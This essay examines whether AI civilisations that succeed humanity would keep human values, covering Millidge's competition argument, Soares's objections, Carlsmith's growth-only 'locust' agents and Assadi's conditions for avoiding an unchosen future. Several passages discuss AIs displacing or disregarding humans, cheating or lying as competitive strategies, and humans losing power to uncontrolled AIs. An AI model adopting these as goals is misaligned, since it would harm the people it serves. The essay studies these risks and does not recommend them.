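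Suppose two AI civilisations succeed humanity in different galaxies. The founders of the first learned affection from being trained on human writing and conduct. The founders of the second cared only about gathering resources. Their descendants competed for a million generations, and those that formed lasting attachments did better, so affection spread. Members of both civilisations now sit with damaged friends, miss friends who are away and give things up for their sake. A visitor could not tell the two civilisations apart, but only the first inherited its affection from humans.

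Someone who holds the partial-continuity view has to decide what it takes for a human value to survive. If successors only need to value the same things, both civilisations do equally well. But then human values could "survive" in aliens who had never heard of humans, which stretches the usual meaning of the word. If survival requires a causal route from us, the second civilisation has no human strand and doesn't count as continuity, though it might still be wonderful for other reasons.

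Taken literally, the fixed-core view counts the second civilisation as a failure too, since nothing human survived there. But Yudkowsky would befriend aliens that had evolved sympathy on their own, so he should also welcome these AIs if they had the rest of the core. The example assumes an exact match, however, and competition would be unlikely to reproduce the whole core.

On the process view, the first civilisation counts as a success if its values developed legitimately. The view gives little guidance on the second, whose values didn't develop from human ones. Suppose instead that the second civilisation's founders began with human affection, lost it under competition and evolved it again. A strict defender of the process view would have to condemn this, because the AIs lost their affection without anyone having a reason to give it up. That seems harsh if exactly the same affection came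 back. Human affection also came from natural selection, so arising through competition can't be enough to discredit a value.

### From competition to affection

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a talk in San Diego in December 2025 that competing AIs might well develop values we would recognise. He was responding to a fear he associates with Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". The fear is that if trillions of AIs can copy themselves and compete for limited resources, those that spend anything on kindness or beauty will lose to those that don't, until only growth matters to anyone.

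Millidge replies that living things have always faced this kind of competition, and it has not made them all alike. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the others. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for the rest, and when one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. Humans evolved love and a sense of justice under the same competition. He also doubts that creatures develop good values as luxuries when competition relaxes, because he thinks relaxed competition mostly produces random drift.

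In Millidge's account, a group that works together can defeat individuals who fight alone, but cheats can exploit it. Creatures that get angry at cheats and punish them therefore do better, and envy helps to stop any member from becoming too powerful. Affection leads creatures to help friends who will help them in turn. Human societies turned these drives into teachable ideas such as duty, charity and justice. Millidge thinks AI societies might do something similar, and might even reinvent liberalism as a way for minds with different goals to work together.

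A standard game illustrates the first step. Two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single meeting, an agent always scores more by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose they meet ten times and one follows tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. A partner who always cheats gets 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while one who always cooperates gets 30.

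But a partner who cheats only in the tenth meeting gets 32. If both know which meeting is the last, both have reason to cheat in it, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, so cooperation can fail from the start. Millidge points out that AIs could live indefinitely and might have no last meeting to plan for.

### When the conditions fail

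Cooperation of this kind needs particular circumstances. Millidge gives six conditions and is candid that AIs may not meet them.

| Condition | Why it favours human-like values | How AIs might fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Weaker agents can join forces against a bully | One AI becomes stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from dealing with others | Trade benefits both sides | AIs with one goal each have little to trade |
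| A need to prevent cheating | Trust and anger at cheats are useful | AIs read one another's minds, so nobody can cheat |
| Repeated dealings and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs merge, leaving no separate partners |
| Good communication | Agents can make agreements | Messages between stars take years |
| Limited computing power | Rules such as "never steal" save effort | AIs calculate the best moment to cheat |

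Power need not be exactly equal. Suppose the strongest AI has a power of 30 and nine others have 10 each. It can beat any one of them, but four together can beat it, so it has reason to treat them well. If its power rises above 90, it no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Millidge thinks there is a wide range between being stronger than any one rival and being stronger than all of them combined, and that coalition politics would flourish in that range. Unaided humans might have a power of 0.001 in this example, so no coalition would gain much by including them.

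If some of the other conditions don't hold, AIs could become more cooperative but less like us. Two AIs that can inspect each other's thoughts don't need trust or anger at cheats. If they merge, they can no longer quarrel or be friends. Cooperation between AIs is therefore poor evidence that they feel affection for each other. Human-like values seem to require that cheating be possible but usually a bad idea.

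The last condition matters because Millidge regards many moral values as shortcuts. People learn not to steal instead of working out the consequences of every possible theft. An AI with enough computing power could work out the consequences each time, so it would keep looking for opportunities to steal, even if it never found a good one.

A commenter on the *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* objects that even a lasting shortcut isn't a value. The commenter used to ask their parents for lifts and stopped almost as soon as the habit was no longer useful. In the same way, an AI that was friendly out of habit would drop its friends once it noticed that it would gain by betraying them. It might take slightly longer to do so than an AI that reconsidered its friendships every day, but to the commenter neither AI's friendliness counts as "real friendship", which requires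 caring about friends for their own sake. Natural selection gave humans that kind of care, but an AI clever enough to see why cooperation is useful may never need it.

Nate Soares, in *Niceness is unnatural*, adds that kindness is only one way to win allies. A reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read could also win them. AIs that did adopt some of their allies' goals might still differ from humans in how fully they adopted them, how patient they were and which kinds of cheating they minded. Soares also suggests that human empathy may depend on people using the same mental machinery to understand themselves and others. An AI with a different design might understand others' pain without feeling anything like it.

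He expects reflection to widen the differences. Suppose an AI notices that it is kind only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. A person who noticed a similar limit in themselves might try to care more about distant strangers, but the AI might conclude that its kindness was a quirk and remove it.

These objections make an exact match between human and AI affection very unlikely. Another commenter on the talk compares human drives to a mouse's leg and says evolution could have produced something as different as a crab's. Both legs are good for walking, so crabs would satisfy someone who wanted there to be walking, but not someone who wanted mice to survive.

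### Affection that leaves humans out

Another commenter on the talk accepts that machines could develop something like trust, play and affection, but calls it "a sleight of hand" to describe these as human values. The machines' affection might not extend to humans, and the machines might not have experiences. The commenter compares them to corporations, which have reputations and usefully keep agreements. But the commenter doesn't care about corporations for their own sake and thinks a world containing nothing else would be dead.

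Affection that excludes outsiders is still recognisably human, since many people love their dogs and eat pigs. AIs that loved one another but removed humans to take their land would resemble us rather closely. Their human-like values therefore wouldn't protect humans, which matters enormously to us. An impartial judge could still count the AIs' friendships as good, while also counting the harm they did to humans.

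The complaint that these AIs might feel nothing is more damaging. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so competition could reproduce every outward sign of affection without the feeling, which is what most people value in it. The first civilisation might have the same defect, because AIs could also learn loving behaviour from humans without feeling love. But inheritance does better on the complaint that the affection might not extend to humans. Affection learned from people may include people from the start, whereas AIs that evolved it among themselves would have had no reason to include us.

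A defender of the talk conceded in the same thread that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness and that the resulting cooperation need not involve humans. That leaves the claim that competition can sometimes produce things we would call good, which human history supports, though it is only one case. By contrast, *The Selfish Machine* takes the evolutionary record to suggest that selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and that altruism needs special conditions, such as kinship or repeated favours.

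### Values that care only about growth

In a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", Joe Carlsmith asked what happens if competition continues for a very long time. He assumes that humans will eventually be unable to compete as workers. That alone wouldn't defeat human values, because a worker can serve someone else's values. Parents can hire a guard to protect their children, and people might similarly have AIs earn money and fight wars for them.

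The values themselves could still be a handicap. Carlsmith distinguishes this from an arms race, in which both sides waste money on weapons and would prefer an agreement to stop. His worst case is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, whereas even a paperclip maximiser would rather keep the metal for paperclips. Nobody can persuade a locust to stop to avoid waste, because it wants to consume things.

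A small advantage could be decisive if it kept compounding. For example, locusts and agents with good values might start with equal resources, but the locusts' holdings might then grow by 1 per cent relative to the other agents' at each step.

| Steps | Share held by agents with good values |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent |
| 100 | 27 per cent |
| 500 | 0.7 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.005 per cent |

If the locusts gained a 1 per cent advantage only once, the good agents would keep nearly half. So the outcome depends on whether the advantage would last, and it might not once every galaxy had an owner who could defend it.

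Carlsmith doesn't assume a locust world would be worthless. Locusts would have to be clever enough to build spaceships and outwit rivals. They might be conscious, if consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself, and they might be varied, as animals are. He is less hopeful about love, because an agent can benefit from cooperating with the strong while neglecting the weak.

Carlsmith and Millidge agree that good traits can be useful. They differ more over whether the connection between good traits and power would survive extreme competition. Friendship may help an agent gain power today, but Carlsmith worries that strong enough selection for power would eliminate traits that were merely associated with it. Millidge's own list of conditions under which the connection would fail partly supports that concern.

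### Copying the winning strategy

Agents with good values could try to beat their rivals by behaving like them. An agent that wants to fill the stars with happy people can build the same probes and weapons as a paperclip maximiser, settle the same galaxies, and turn to its own goal once the territory is secure. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* traces an argument of this kind to Carl Shulman in 2012. Carlsmith uses Paul Christiano's term, the "strategy-stealing assumption", for the underlying idea that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can adopt anyone else's strategy.

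Kind people can save now and spend on kindness later, which is a good answer to the simple fear that they will lose because they spend too much on it. But this takes extraordinary patience, and Assadi doubts that people would necessarily give up present comforts for such distant benefits.

Good agents also can't copy some strategies without doing wrong. Carlsmith mentions lying, stealing, and methods of growth that cause great suffering. An agent that tortured billions of workers to win a galaxy could not undo that by treating the next billions well. Good agents may also need to protect fragile humans, or to stop and think while reckless rivals press ahead. And agents who acted for ages as if only growth mattered might come to value it for its own sake, leaving no one who wanted to use the accumulated resources for anything else.

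How much locusts would take depends partly on whether settled galaxies are easy to defend. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that they are at perhaps 80 per cent, and so estimates that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence about space warfare. The commenter also worries about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, even strong defences would not help.

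### Will competition ever stop shaping values?

Many predictions about AI assume that competition will stop shaping values once AIs can build successors that share their values exactly. The values dominant at that point would then last, and competition would decide only who owns what. An older argument holds that competition may never stop shaping values.

An AI that insists on copying its values exactly must check each new design before using it, and may have to reject a brilliant one that it can't fully understand. An AI that is happy for any of its descendants to become powerful can skip the checks and expand sooner. Carlsmith lists this indifference among the possible advantages of bad values. Distance makes exact copying harder to ensure. Millidge observes that a probe in a remote galaxy could exchange only a few thoughts with home over billions of years, so an AI that feared its probe's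 values would change might decide not to send it. AIs that sent probes anyway would have more descendants.

This pressure has a limit, because an AI that passed on nothing of itself would leave no descendants like it, however many machines it built. Competition should therefore favour AIs that copy themselves into their successors with an intermediate degree of faithfulness, probably a lower one where there is unclaimed territory to seize. Human values could last a long time under these conditions, much as people still carry traits from very distant ancestors, but nobody could guarantee that any particular value would survive.

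This is a problem for the fixed-core view, which relies on a guarantee. The implications for the partial-continuity view are more mixed, because the same pressure would work against a paperclip maximiser, which must also make sure that its successors care about paperclips. One defender of the argument compares the likely result to a future run by an unknown alien species, and guesses that it would be about a tenth as good as one in which humans stayed in control. On that estimate, it would still be far better than a future devoted to paperclips.

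### Three ways to escape

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they won fights over territory. But early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers. Nobody compared the two ways of life and chose farming for the world, and groups that preferred to hunt mostly had to move, take up farming or die.

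He thinks humanity could avoid such a future only under at least one of three conditions:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread.
- Separate powers could coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot a day. They policed the system themselves.
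- Defence could be so much easier than attack that people could safely ignore their competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

If all three fail, Assadi sees no way to prevent an evolutionary future. So its probability must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

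With invented values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.21. This is a minimum, because a condition could hold and still not help. For example, a world government might last a million years and then break up, leaving competition to shape the much longer period that followed. The figure also assumes that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AIs. A 20 per cent chance that one of these happens would lower the minimum to about 0.17.

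Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs about the future. That confidence can be spread across the conditions, though. Someone who gave each condition an 80 per cent chance of holding, even if the earlier ones had failed, would get a minimum probability of only 0.8 per cent.

AI could help with all three, for example by enforcing laws or keeping a permanent record of human values. Rivals might also build robots together to enforce their treaties. But each side would have to trust the shared code, and a 2015 programming contest showed how hard that could be. Entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked innocent but would let a country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead.

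Meeting these conditions has its own dangers. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require somebody to stop locusts from arising or growing too strong, and he finds this frightening. He compares it to Cronus eating his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. A government powerful enough to prevent every harmful form of competition could also prevent the arguments and experiments through which people improve their values, in which case it would have avoided an evolutionary future by imposing lock-in.

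Choosing a future also doesn't make it good. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) holds competition responsible for all the world's suffering but thinks that ending competition on a large scale probably wouldn't end the suffering. And a future nobody chose can turn out well. Few people today would give up medicine and music to go back to foraging, even though they owe both partly to the shift away from foraging, which made their ancestors' lives worse.
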